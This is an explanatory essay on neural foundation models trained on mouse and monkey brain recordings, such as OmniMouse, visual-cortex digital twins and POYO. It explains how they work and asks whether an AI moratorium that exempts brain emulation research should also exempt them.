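# Foundation models of neural activity and how an AI moratorium should treat them

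## Brain recordings, foundation models and the question a moratorium raises

A neural foundation model is a large artificial neural network trained on recordings of brain activity, pooled from many sessions or many animals, to predict what neurons will do. The word "foundation" comes from language modelling, where developers train one large network on a broad range of text and then adapt it to particular tasks. A neural foundation model learns statistical regularities in brain recordings, much as a chatbot's network does with sentences, and contains no description of cell membranes or synapses. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay by a neuroscientist in The Transmitter, makes this comparison with language models and adds that if one network can learn from many different animals, their brain activity presumably shares something like an alphabet and a grammar.

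In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on more than 150 billion samples of activity from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The recordings span 323 sessions in which the mice ran on a wheel while being shown movies, photographs and test patterns. Much of the model's design comes from language modelling, but it cannot write text or code. It outputs only predicted neural activity and five measurements of behaviour: running speed, the pupil's horizontal and vertical position, its size, and how fast that size is changing.

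Suppose governments agreed to a moratorium on advanced AI, a binding halt, with stated thresholds and exemptions, on developing more capable systems. Some people who want such a halt also want brain emulation research to continue under it. A regulator would then have to decide whether OmniMouse is a scientific instrument or a general learning system whose training data happen to come from neurons. The main evidence on this is about what happens to such models as they grow, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the recordings contain and how researchers score predictions.

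### What the recordings contain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Two methods follow individual neurons in large numbers, and both require surgery.

In electrophysiology, researchers insert electrodes into the tissue and measure voltage directly. The timing is precise and a recording can run for as long as the experiment needs, but it captures relatively few neurons. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, each Neuropixels probe, a widely used type of silicon needle, records a few hundred neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-density probes have recorded at most several thousand at once.

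Calcium imaging can record many neurons at once, but it times their spikes imprecisely. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers use mice whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and film the glow through a window in the skull. Software then finds the cells in the film and estimates their spiking from the brightness. The microscope has to sweep across the tissue, so it returns to each cell only a few times a second (6 to 14 times in the OmniMouse data). The glow also fades slowly, so two spikes a few hundredths of a second apart may look like one slightly brighter flash. Schons cites one project that filmed about 75,000 mouse neurons for about two hours, and newer methods that have reached a million. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's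 neurons at once with single-spike precision.

Willeke and colleagues count about 2.3 million neurons, so the 150 billion samples average some 65,000 per neuron, or a little over two hours of recording at eight samples a second. The dataset covers very many neurons, each for a fairly short time. The number of distinct neurons is somewhat lower than 2.3 million, because the same cell can be recorded in more than one session, or more than once in a single session when neighbouring imaging planes cut through it.

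### Scoring a prediction against a noisy brain

A neuron responds differently each time the same film clip plays. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this variation to randomness in neural processes, ongoing activity unrelated to the stimulus, and noise from the recording device. The animal's internal state also changes between presentations, which alters the strength of the response.

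The usual score is a correlation, which is 1 when the prediction and the recording rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Single-trial correlation compares the prediction with the recording from one presentation of the stimulus, without correcting for noise. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect prediction of the repeatable part of the response would reach. If the repeatable part has variance S and the noise is independent of it with variance N, the ceiling for one presentation is √(S / (S + N)).

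If a neuron has S = 1 and N = 3, a quarter of the variation in its recorded activity is repeatable. Its responses to two presentations of the same clip will correlate with each other at 0.25, and a perfect model will correlate with either response at √0.25, or 0.5. The derivation in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) shows that the square root appears because the recording contains noise and the perfect model's prediction does not. A model that scores 0.35 on this neuron has therefore reached 70 percent of the ceiling. If the experimenters play the clip ten times and average the responses, the noise variance falls to 0.3, the ceiling rises to about 0.88, and the same model scores about 0.61. Raw scores from experiments with different amounts of noise or averaging are therefore not comparable.

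Corrected scores can also mislead. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model at 70 percent of the ceiling explains 49 percent of the explainable variance. Published work sometimes confuses the two measures. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) report that *TRIBE*, a model that predicts human brain scans, reaches a correlation at 54 percent of the ceiling, but they describe this as 54 percent of explainable variance, when the correct figure is about 30 percent. The ceiling is also an estimate, and Maier and colleagues found that existing methods put it too low in various settings, which inflates the models' corrected scores.

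The ceiling in the example applies to a model that receives only the stimulus, and this restriction matters a good deal for foundation models. Some of what counts as noise there is shared by many neurons, as when a change in alertness raises the activity of a whole population at once. A model that also receives the activity of neighbouring cells can predict part of that shared variation, and may exceed a ceiling computed for the stimulus alone. Willeke and colleagues test their model with and without this neighbouring activity, and they report uncorrected single-trial correlation throughout so that the tasks stay comparable.

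### How the networks learn

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which start out random. Training consists of making a prediction, measuring the error, changing every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this very many times. The part of OmniMouse that all the animals share comes in sizes from about 1 million to 300 million parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

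Tokens are the units in which data enter such a network. In text, a token is a word or part of one. When neuroscientists state the size of a dataset, a neural token is one recorded sample of one neuron's activity, and the 150 billion is a count of these. The network's input tokens may be larger. Willeke and colleagues resample the activity to 30 values a second and pack ten consecutive values from one neuron into each input token, starting a new token every five values. They add learned labels for the neuron, the session and the animal to each token.

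OmniMouse is a transformer, the design behind most language models. The central step of a transformer is attention, which uses the same arithmetic for text and for mouse data. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of token i with the key of every token j to get a match score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. (The weight on token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the lists.) It then updates token i using the weighted average of the values. A token for one neuron at one moment can therefore draw on whichever other neurons, video frames or earlier moments proved informative during training.

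Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses a big, mixed dataset. Usually, the network learns to fill in parts of the data that have been hidden. Willeke and colleagues hide the final second of activity from up to 3,072 neurons and give the network 119 different combinations of earlier activity, other neurons' activity, the video and the animal's behaviour. This teaches one network encoding (predicting neural activity from a stimulus), forecasting (predicting future activity from past activity) and, when the behaviour is also hidden, decoding (predicting behaviour from neural activity). Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a small dataset of interest, such as recordings from a few particular mice. It doesn't have to change the whole network. In one test, Willeke and colleagues froze the shared part and trained only the parameters specific to individual neurons and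 animals.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the computation used to train a model is usually measured in total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training a transformer takes six FLOP per parameter per input token, so a model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Treaty drafts and AI laws tend to set their thresholds in total training FLOP, not in FLOP per second, which measures a computer's speed.

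### Fitted models and emulations

Biophysical simulation is an older way to model the same piece of brain. The modeller writes equations for how each cell's voltage changes as currents cross its membrane, connects the cells through synapses according to known anatomy, and runs the simulation forward in time. Schons describes a 2020 model by Billeh and colleagues with about 52,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex, the region that OmniMouse also covers. Its builders inferred the connections from several physiological datasets, then tuned them until the simulated firing resembled recordings from live animals. So biophysical models are also fitted to data, and they often have more free parameters than the data can determine. A detailed model of a single neuron can have 50,000, and quite different settings may reproduce the same recording.

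The difference is that each parameter in a biophysical model represents something specific in the tissue, such as the density of an ion channel or the strength of a synapse, while a parameter in a model like OmniMouse does not. A researcher using a biophysical model can set a channel's density to zero to see what a drug that blocks the channel might do.

Whole brain emulation is more demanding than either, because it requires a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model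 may imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

By that standard OmniMouse is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it covers only a small part of a mouse. It is still part of emulation research. Zanichelli and colleagues want large recordings of activity to set the parameters of emulations and check the results, and they count benchmarks that score predictions of future neural activity among the field's recent advances. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lists two ways to simulate brains to make AI safer. The first is to build biophysically detailed models from wiring diagrams and recordings. The second, which needs no wiring diagram, is to train networks on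 brain activity and behaviour and place them in virtual bodies.

### Why a pause might spare emulation research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes the best-known case for combining a halt with work on the human mind. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. It expects this because alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has in its view progressed far too slowly. A halt would only give people more time to solve that problem. According to a footnote in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They want people to enhance human cognition first, for instance by uploading (emulating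 a person's brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced humans are easier to trust than machines because humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, since the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, calls augmenting human intelligence one of the most hopeful strategies available, though not one guaranteed to succeed. The plan needs a long pause. Schons thinks that robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if it comes at all, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger. A moratorium that stopped brain modelling along with other AI work would block the strategy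 that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use.

Not everyone who favours a pause accepts this. In the online discussion of MIRI's strategy update, one commenter objects that even the kindest person, once uploaded and enhanced, could destroy everyone else by accident, because people are as safe as they are only while no one is vastly more powerful than the rest. Another replies that uploads would still be safer than a superintelligence produced by machine learning, but ranks a moratorium above both. Mineault and colleagues, who are sympathetic to brain-based approaches, also grant that a naive copy of a human mind would reproduce its vices.

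Even a government that accepts the argument for exempting brain emulation has to define what the exemption covers, and neural foundation models are hard to classify. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on principles of the brain, and emulating a brain outright. The exemption is meant for the third. A network that learns from neural recordings can help with emulation, but whatever it reveals about how brains compute could also help someone design a brain-inspired AI that doesn't emulate anyone. Training methods developed for these networks can also be useful for other AI. The method that Willeke and colleagues developed for OmniMouse set a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

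One possible answer is that these models are scientific instruments. On this view, a neural foundation model helps researchers study recordings roughly as a microscope helps them study tissue. Its outputs, including its errors, are about the neurons and behaviour of an animal such as a mouse. A moratorium that exempts emulation research should therefore exempt these models too, perhaps with some reporting requirements.

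The rival answer is that they are general learning systems. They use the same architecture, training procedure and hardware as frontier AI, and the source of the data does not determine what a large enough network will learn from it. On this view, a moratorium should hold them to the same limits as any other network, because an exemption for brain data would let developers keep improving the methods whose development it was meant to stop.

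## Digital twins that predict how visual cortex responds to video

The argument that neural foundation models are scientific instruments is easiest to make for digital twins. A digital twin is a model fitted to recordings of one animal's neurons that predicts how those neurons would respond to new stimuli. Researchers run a video through the model instead of showing it to the animal, then test the most interesting predictions in a live mouse.

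*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example. Its model predicts activity in mouse visual cortex from the video on the screen and the mouse's eye direction, running speed and pupil size. Unlike OmniMouse, it does not take recorded neural activity as input, so it does encoding but not forecasting or decoding.

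### Earlier models with a shared core

Early models of visual neurons were much simpler. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* traces their development from linear-nonlinear models to small neural networks and then to deep ones. A linear-nonlinear model applies one filter to the image for each neuron and passes the result through a simple curve. Researchers have built the deep models in two ways. Task-driven models start from a network already trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and use its internal features to predict neurons' responses. Data-driven models learn everything from recordings of neurons.

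A single neuron supplies far too little data to train a deep network, so data-driven models split the network into a core, which computes visual features shared by all neurons, and a readout, a small set of numbers for each neuron. *V1T* (2023) credits Lurz and colleagues (2021) and Franke and colleagues (2022) with the version that became the standard for mouse primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical stage of vision. Their core is convolutional. It slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern wherever it appears. Their readout gives each neuron one position in the image and a weighted sum of the features there. This needs few parameters per neuron and suits V1, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field. *V1T* replaced the convolutional core with a transformer.

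The Sensorium competitions gave these models a common test, first on still images in 2022 and then on video in 2023. For the video contest, the organisers released recordings of about 8,000 V1 neurons in each of ten mice. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026) report in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* that the organisers' baseline models reached single-trial correlations between 0.106 and 0.197, and the top three entries reached 0.243, 0.265 and 0.291. These scores are uncorrected, unlike those that Wang and colleagues report. Entrants tried recurrent networks, transformers and convolutions, and the winner was mainly convolutional. Willeke and colleagues later ran OmniMouse on the same benchmark.

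### From a video frame to a predicted response

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a mouse stands on a treadmill with its head held still while videos play on a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye. A microscope records calcium signals in the visual cortex six or seven times a second, and a camera films the eye. The model processes these data in four modules.

The perspective module corrects for eye position. The mouse can still move its eyes, so the same frame may land on different parts of the retina at different moments. A very small network converts the pupil's position in the camera image into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces a straight line from each point on a model retina to the monitor and records the brightness there.

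Running and arousal also change how strongly visual cortex responds, and the pupil widens with arousal. The modulation module takes in running speed and pupil size. It is a small recurrent network, so it carries information from one time step to the next. It condenses the animal's recent state into six numbers in one version of the model and sixteen in another (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*).

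Most of the computation happens in the core. Its first stage applies convolutions across both time and the image, so a filter can detect, say, an edge drifting left. Wang and colleagues shifted these filters in time to keep future frames from influencing a prediction. The second stage is a convolutional LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a memory for every position in the image and learns what to store, erase and pass on. This stage also receives the summary of the animal's state. At each moment the core outputs 512 maps of the visual field, each giving the strength of one learned feature at every position.

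The readout turns these maps into the activity of individual neurons. For each neuron it holds two coordinates, 512 weights and an offset. It looks up the 512 feature values at the neuron's coordinates, a list h, and computes the response as

r = exp(h·w + b),

where w is the list of weights and b is the offset. The exponential keeps the predicted activity positive. A mouse with 9,000 recorded neurons still needs more than four million fitted numbers of this kind, which is why a new animal has to watch some video before it can have a twin.

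Wang and colleagues trained all four modules together to minimise the sum of r − y·log(r) over neurons and moments, where r is the predicted activity and y is the recorded activity. This loss assumes that a neuron's variability grows with its average activity, as it does for random counts. It gave predictions 9.6 percent more accurate than ordinary squared error did. Leaving out either of the elaborate behavioural modules reduced accuracy only slightly, by 2.3 percent for the perspective module and 2.8 percent for the modulation module. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's advantage to the larger amount of training data. According to the 2026 correction, the model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of four separately parameterised copies of the modulation, core and readout modules.

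The standard core is therefore convolutional and recurrent, without attention. Wang and colleagues also built a version that adds attention to the recurrent stage. In that version, attention compares places in the visual field at one moment and the recurrent memory handles time, whereas attention in OmniMouse can link different neurons and different moments. With all the training data, the two versions predicted about equally well. With only four minutes of video from a new mouse, the version without attention did better, either because its built-in assumptions suit the problem or because the other version needed more tuning. The twin Wang and colleagues released as public code uses attention. A rule aimed at transformers would have to distinguish between two models that do the same job about equally well.

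None of these components is specific to brains, which gives some support to the rival view that neural foundation models are general learning systems. The convolutional LSTM, for example, comes from a 2015 paper on forecasting rainfall. But the assembled model can output activity only for the neurons in its readout, and half of its modules correct for the eye movements and alertness of a mouse in front of a screen.

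### How accurate the twins are and how much data they need

Wang and colleagues measure how well the model's predictions correlate with each neuron's average response over repeated showings of a clip, as a fraction of the noise ceiling. They first trained the model separately on each recording session. It scored 25 to 46 percent higher than the previous best video model, from Sinz and colleagues in 2018, on the same data from three mice. In newly recorded mice, it predicted responses in three higher visual areas about as well as in V1, even though neurons in higher areas respond to more complex features.

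They then pretrained one core on eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas to natural video. Assuming the neurons and minutes were spread evenly across the mice, that is roughly three billion neural tokens, about a fiftieth of the OmniMouse dataset.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the core had learned something that mice have in common by freezing it and fitting only the other three modules to four new mice, each with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons. For comparison, they trained models of the same design from scratch on each new mouse. They varied the amount of training video from 4 to 76 minutes. With the frozen core, less than 30 minutes of video was enough for the median neuron to score above 0.65 in every mouse, while the models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes.

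A score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42 percent of the explainable variance, so more than half of the repeatable response is still unexplained. The unexplained share is larger if the estimated ceiling is too low.

In a harder test, the one the paper's title refers to, Wang and colleagues showed the new mice stimuli that no part of any model had trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, noise patterns moving in one direction, and fields of moving dots. The models with the frozen core predicted the responses better than those trained from scratch, and needed much less data. For the striped patches, the frozen-core models passed a median score of 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, while the others needed more than an hour to reach it. This is real generalisation, since earlier models trained on natural video had done poorly on artificial patterns.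 But it is narrow, because every stimulus was grey-scale and shown on a monitor to a mouse that had no task to perform.

The twins also reproduce classical measurements of single neurons. Many cells in visual cortex respond best to edges at one particular angle. Wang and colleagues measured this preferred angle for about 30,000 neurons in three mice, both in the animals and in their twins. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preference, the two measurements differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser cut-off that included 43 percent of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. The agreement is therefore good for neurons with a clear preference, but most neurons did not meet even the looser cut-off.

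### Predicting anatomy from activity

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), in which researchers filmed the activity of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. They then cut the tissue into very thin slices, imaged the slices with an electron microscope, and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

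The team had to finish all 14 recording sessions quickly, so each yielded an average of only about 42 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch on single sessions reached median scores between 0.48 and 0.65. Using the frozen core raised the medians to between 0.58 and 0.76. Researchers can use the resulting twin to predict how the recorded neurons would have responded to new videos, even though those neurons no longer exist.

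Wang and colleagues call a neuron's 512 readout weights its functional barcode. Some MICrONS neurons were recorded in more than one session, and a neuron's barcodes from different sessions resembled each other more than they resembled its neighbours' barcodes. Wang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict a neuron's visual area and cell type from its barcode. It picked the right visual area out of four 68 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. It picked the right excitatory cell type out of 11, which anatomists had defined by shape, 32 percent of the time, against 9 percent by chance.

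The cell-type classifier might have been picking up noise levels, because different cell types sit at different depths in the cortex and recordings from deeper tissue are noisier. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing a classifier that had only each cell's depth with one that had both its depth and its barcode. The second fitted the data significantly better, so the barcodes do contain information about cell type beyond depth, but the 32 percent figure doesn't show how much.

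A study of dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive most of their inputs, gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, Weis and colleagues (2025) noticed that some neurons at the bottom of cortical layer 4 have lower dendrites that don't extend into layer 5. They measured how far the lower dendrites sit above or below each cell body and predicted this from the barcode, with a correlation of 0.41. Depth alone did slightly better, at 0.46. Adding the barcode to depth brought the correlation to 0.53, a modest gain that raised the explained variance from 21 to 28 percent.

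Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) studied connections between neurons in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They started with 148 neurons whose axons, or output fibres, human proofreaders had traced, and 4,811 neurons that receive synapses from them. Two neurons can connect only where an axon and a dendrite meet, so the team compared the connected neurons with others whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the same axon without forming a synapse. The connected neurons responded more like the sending neuron than the unconnected ones did.

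The twin's readout stores what a neuron responds to (the weights) separately from where in the visual field it responds (the coordinates), so each could be compared with the wiring. A neuron's axon tended to run near neurons that were similar to it in either respect, but only similarity in the weights was associated with whether a synapse formed where they met. Ding, Fahey and colleagues repeated their main analyses with response similarities taken directly from the recordings and found the same general pattern, so it is not an artefact of the model. But the effect is a tendency across thousands of pairs. The correlation between two neurons' response similarity and the size of the synapse joining them was only 0.032, which is too weak for anyone to draw a wiring diagram from the barcodes.

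The twin received no anatomical data, but its weights can help predict anatomy because a neuron's responses depend on its inputs, which depend on its area, layer, shape and connections. Cells that are anatomically alike therefore tend to respond alike. The shared core describes every neuron with the same 512 features, so cells that respond alike end up with similar weights, and the barcode makes this link between structure and function easy to measure. The anatomical knowledge comes from the electron microscope. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on cells whose types anatomists had already labelled, and Ding, Fahey and colleagues compared cells that they already knew to be connected. The twin alone cannot output a cell type or a synapse, so for brain emulation it can help check or interpret a wiring diagram but cannot replace one.

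### Experiments on the model, confirmed in mice

A mouse can watch a screen for perhaps an hour or two in a session, but a model has no such limit. In an experiment run on a model, which neuroscientists call *in silico*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues ran 250 new ten-second clips through the MICrONS twin to estimate how similarly pairs of neurons respond. Only six of the clips shown to the real mouse were repeated ten times each. The team had enough recordings from a separate group of mice to check the method. In those mice, the twins' estimates were closer to a benchmark of 30 repeated clips than direct measurements from six clips were.

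A stricter test is to use the model to design new stimuli and then show them to the animal. Optimising an image against a model tends to expose the model's mistakes, because the search will exploit any feature to which the model wrongly responds. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran such a test to learn which changes to an image leave a V1 neuron's response intact. On the first day they recorded each mouse's neurons while showing it 5,100 photographs, and overnight they trained a model on the recordings. For each neuron they searched for the image with the strongest predicted response, then for 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85 percent of that response. On the second day they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons.

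The prediction largely held. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, responses to the varied images averaged 75 percent of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85 percent. Control images, made by altering the best image less and in random directions, drove 55 percent as much activity as the varied images.

For many neurons, the images had an unexpected structure in which one part of the receptive field (the patch of the visual field that affects the cell) required a fixed pattern, while the other part responded to any piece of a particular texture. The team tested this by building new images with that structure. These drove 86 percent as much activity as the original varied images, while images with texture over the whole patch drove 31 percent as much. Such cells might help a mouse find the edges of objects, where one texture gives way to another.

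This pattern would have been hard to find by searching photographs. The team ran 41 million natural image patches through the model, and only 0.006 percent had predicted responses as strong as those to the designed images. Showing a mouse all 41 million patches, at half a second each, would take nearly eight months of continuous viewing.

In their main experiment, Ding, Tran and colleagues used a small convolutional network for still images, not the video twin of Wang and colleagues. They checked the video twin in three more mice. They trained a small network on the twin's predicted responses to still images, designed images with that network, and showed them to the mice. The varied images drove responses 80 percent as strong as the response to the best image. This check let them apply the method to the MICrONS twin, where they found that receiving neurons tolerate more variation than the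 neurons that send them signals.

In all of this work, researchers use the model to predict a result and then test the prediction in the animal, as one would expect with a scientific instrument. Other researchers study the model itself by examining its internal representations, as in *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) and *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026).

### Reconstructing the video from the neurons

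Researchers can also use an encoding model to reconstruct the video an animal was watching from its neural activity. Bauer and colleagues did this with the winning model from the 2023 Sensorium competition. They began with a plain grey video and had the model predict the neurons' responses to it. They compared the prediction with the recorded activity, calculated how to change each pixel to reduce the mismatch, adjusted the pixels, and repeated this 1,000 times. The model's parameters stayed fixed. The model also received the mouse's recorded running speed and pupil data, so the method reconstructs the video but not the behaviour.

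Bauer and colleagues reconstructed 50 ten-second clips from the neural activity of five mice, using a single showing of each clip. Within the part of the screen that the recorded neurons cover, the reconstructions' pixels correlated with the originals at 0.57. Earlier work on still images in awake mice had reached 0.24, but they warn that the two tasks are hard to compare. Averaging the reconstructions from seven separately trained copies of the model improved the correlation by 28 percent, mostly, they think, by cancelling noise. Discarding half of the roughly 8,000 neurons per mouse lowered the correlation by only about 10 percent. Each copy of the model took about an hour per clip on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, which is little computing by AI standards. The reconstructions are blurry, partly because the model's input resolution is about three times coarser than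 a mouse's eyesight.

Bauer and colleagues deliberately left out image generators, which can fill in plausible detail that the brain activity doesn't contain. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did use a generator in *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*. They trained a network to extract a rough layout and some information about content from the activity of 7,863 neurons in one mouse, then passed both to a video generator that other developers had trained on ordinary video. The resulting reconstructions look much more lifelike. A reconstruction was closer in content to its own clip than to another clip in 81.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 54.1 percent for the best of the simpler methods and 50 percent for guessing. On pixel-by-pixel measures, the method had no consistent advantage. When Huang and colleagues switched off the content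 signal, the generator kept roughly the right layout but made up the rest. Cyclists vanished from two reconstructions, and something like a face appeared in one of them.

The same study used encoding models to combine neurons that nobody had recorded together. Huang and colleagues fitted the models to 11 datasets, including one from MICrONS, predicted each population's response to the same clips, and pooled the predictions into a virtual population of 116,705 neurons. Reconstruction from this population reached 92.8 percent on the comparison test. Much of the improvement may come from predicted activity lacking the noise of a real recording. Accuracy fell to 92.0 percent when the team replaced about 13 percent of the predicted responses with real ones, and to 91.5 percent when they set those same responses to zero. The real recordings therefore improved accuracy by only about half a percentage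 point over no signal.

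## Transformers trained on the activity of many neurons and animals

A digital twin takes video as its input, which works for visual cortex because experimenters control what the animal sees. Most of the brain receives input that can't be filmed. For example, nobody can write down the signals that a monkey's motor cortex receives when the monkey reaches for a target. Another family of neural foundation models therefore learns from recorded neural activity and needs no description of a stimulus. These models predict some neurons' activity from that of others, future activity from past activity, or the animal's behaviour. Most are transformers, and most train on electrode recordings.

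### Recordings with no neurons in common

*A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (Azabou, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes the lack of a shared vocabulary as the main technical obstacle. A language model can apply what it learned from one English book to another because both use the same words, but no particular neuron in one mouse matches a particular neuron in another. Even in a single animal, the electrodes shift slightly in the tissue, so they record a different set of cells from day to day. *Neural Data Transformer 2* (Ye, Collinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that brain implants that record spikes typically need recalibration within hours.

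A simple example shows how two designs handle this. Suppose an electrode records three neurons, A, B and C, for 100 milliseconds. A fires at 3, 27 and 31 milliseconds, B at 46, and C at 29 and 88.

The original Neural Data Transformer, or NDT, cuts time into bins and counts each neuron's spikes in each bin. With bins of 20 milliseconds, the recording becomes a small table:

| Time bin | A | B | C |
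|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–40 ms | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 40–60 ms | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60–80 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80–100 ms | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is one input token, so the network receives five tokens, and attention relates one moment to another. Binning loses some timing, since the second row does not show that C fired between two spikes from A. This format also ties the network to these three neurons. A recording of four neurons would produce rows of four numbers, which the network cannot process. Another recording of three neurons would fit, but its first column would represent a different neuron. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026) points out that the original design had no learned label for each neuron and no way to join sessions.

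One remedy is stitching, which gives each session its own matrix to convert a row of counts into a list of fixed length. If that length is 128, the toy recording needs 384 extra parameters and a recording from 200 electrodes needs 25,600. Ye and colleagues warn that a network can easily overfit so many parameters when a patient has provided only a few dozen trials. Their model, NDT2, borrows a method from image transformers and groups the neurons into patches, with one token for each patch in each bin. With patches of two neurons, the toy recording would have ten tokens, five for A and B and five for C and a blank. NDT2 also receives learned tokens that identify the session, subject and task.

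Neither remedy is clearly better. Stitching helped little in Ye and colleagues' monkey recordings, while NDT2 improved with pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* that NDT with stitching beat NDT2 on every measure in mouse recordings with an average of 676 neurons.

### One token for each spike

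Azabou and colleagues' model, POYO (Pre-training On manY neurOns), represents each spike as a token instead of using bins. Each token consists of the neuron's identity and the time of the spike. The toy recording becomes six tokens: (A, 3), (A, 27), (C, 29), (A, 31), (B, 46) and (C, 88). The tokens preserve the order of the spikes, and silence takes up no tokens.

The network represents each neuron's identity as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per neuron. Training adjusts these rows along with the network's other parameters, so neurons with similar roles can end up with similar embeddings. A recording can contain any number of neurons because each one adds a row.

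The network encodes each token's time by rotating its query and key. It treats each as a set of two-dimensional arrows and turns every arrow by an angle ωt, proportional to the token's time t. Turning two arrows by ωt₁ and ωt₂ changes the angle between them by ω(t₁ − t₂), so the match score between two tokens depends on how far apart in time they are, not on when the recording began.

A busy second of recording might contain 10,000 spikes. Ordinary attention would compare each spike with every other, which takes 100 million match scores per layer. POYO reduces this number with cross-attention, in which 512 learned tokens, called latents, supply the queries and the spikes supply the keys and values. This step takes about 5 million scores and happens only once. Later layers compare the latents only with each other, which takes about 260,000 scores per layer.

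In the toy recording, suppose one latent gives the six spikes, in time order, weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The latent then receives a mixture of 70 percent A's value, 15 percent B's and 15 percent C's. The result is always 512 lists of the same length, however many neurons and spikes there are. To decode behaviour, the network runs cross-attention again, with a query for each moment of interest, and converts the output into a quantity such as hand speed.

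Calcium imaging needs a different scheme because it records a brightness value for each cell in every frame. POYO+, a later version for such data, makes one token for each neuron at each time step, which would give 15 tokens for three neurons and five steps. Depending on the scheme, the same tenth of a second can be five, six, ten or fifteen tokens.

In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) count the tokens in one set of mouse recordings in three ways. They get 19.2 billion with one token per spike, 138 billion with one per neuron per 20-millisecond bin, and 101 million with one per bin. The largest count is about 1,400 times the smallest, and it is the one comparable to OmniMouse's 150 billion neural tokens. A rule that counted training tokens would therefore depend heavily on how a developer divided the data into tokens. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token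 is also unreliable for a model like POYO, because most of its parameters process the latents rather than the individual spikes.

### Why other animals' recordings help at all

To use POYO on new neurons, researchers can freeze the whole network and train only new rows in the table and a label for the new session. Azabou and colleagues call this unit identification (a "unit" is what the electrode software counts as one neuron, though it may be several). They pretrained a model on 100 sessions from three monkeys and tested how well it decoded hand velocity, scored by R², the share of variance explained.

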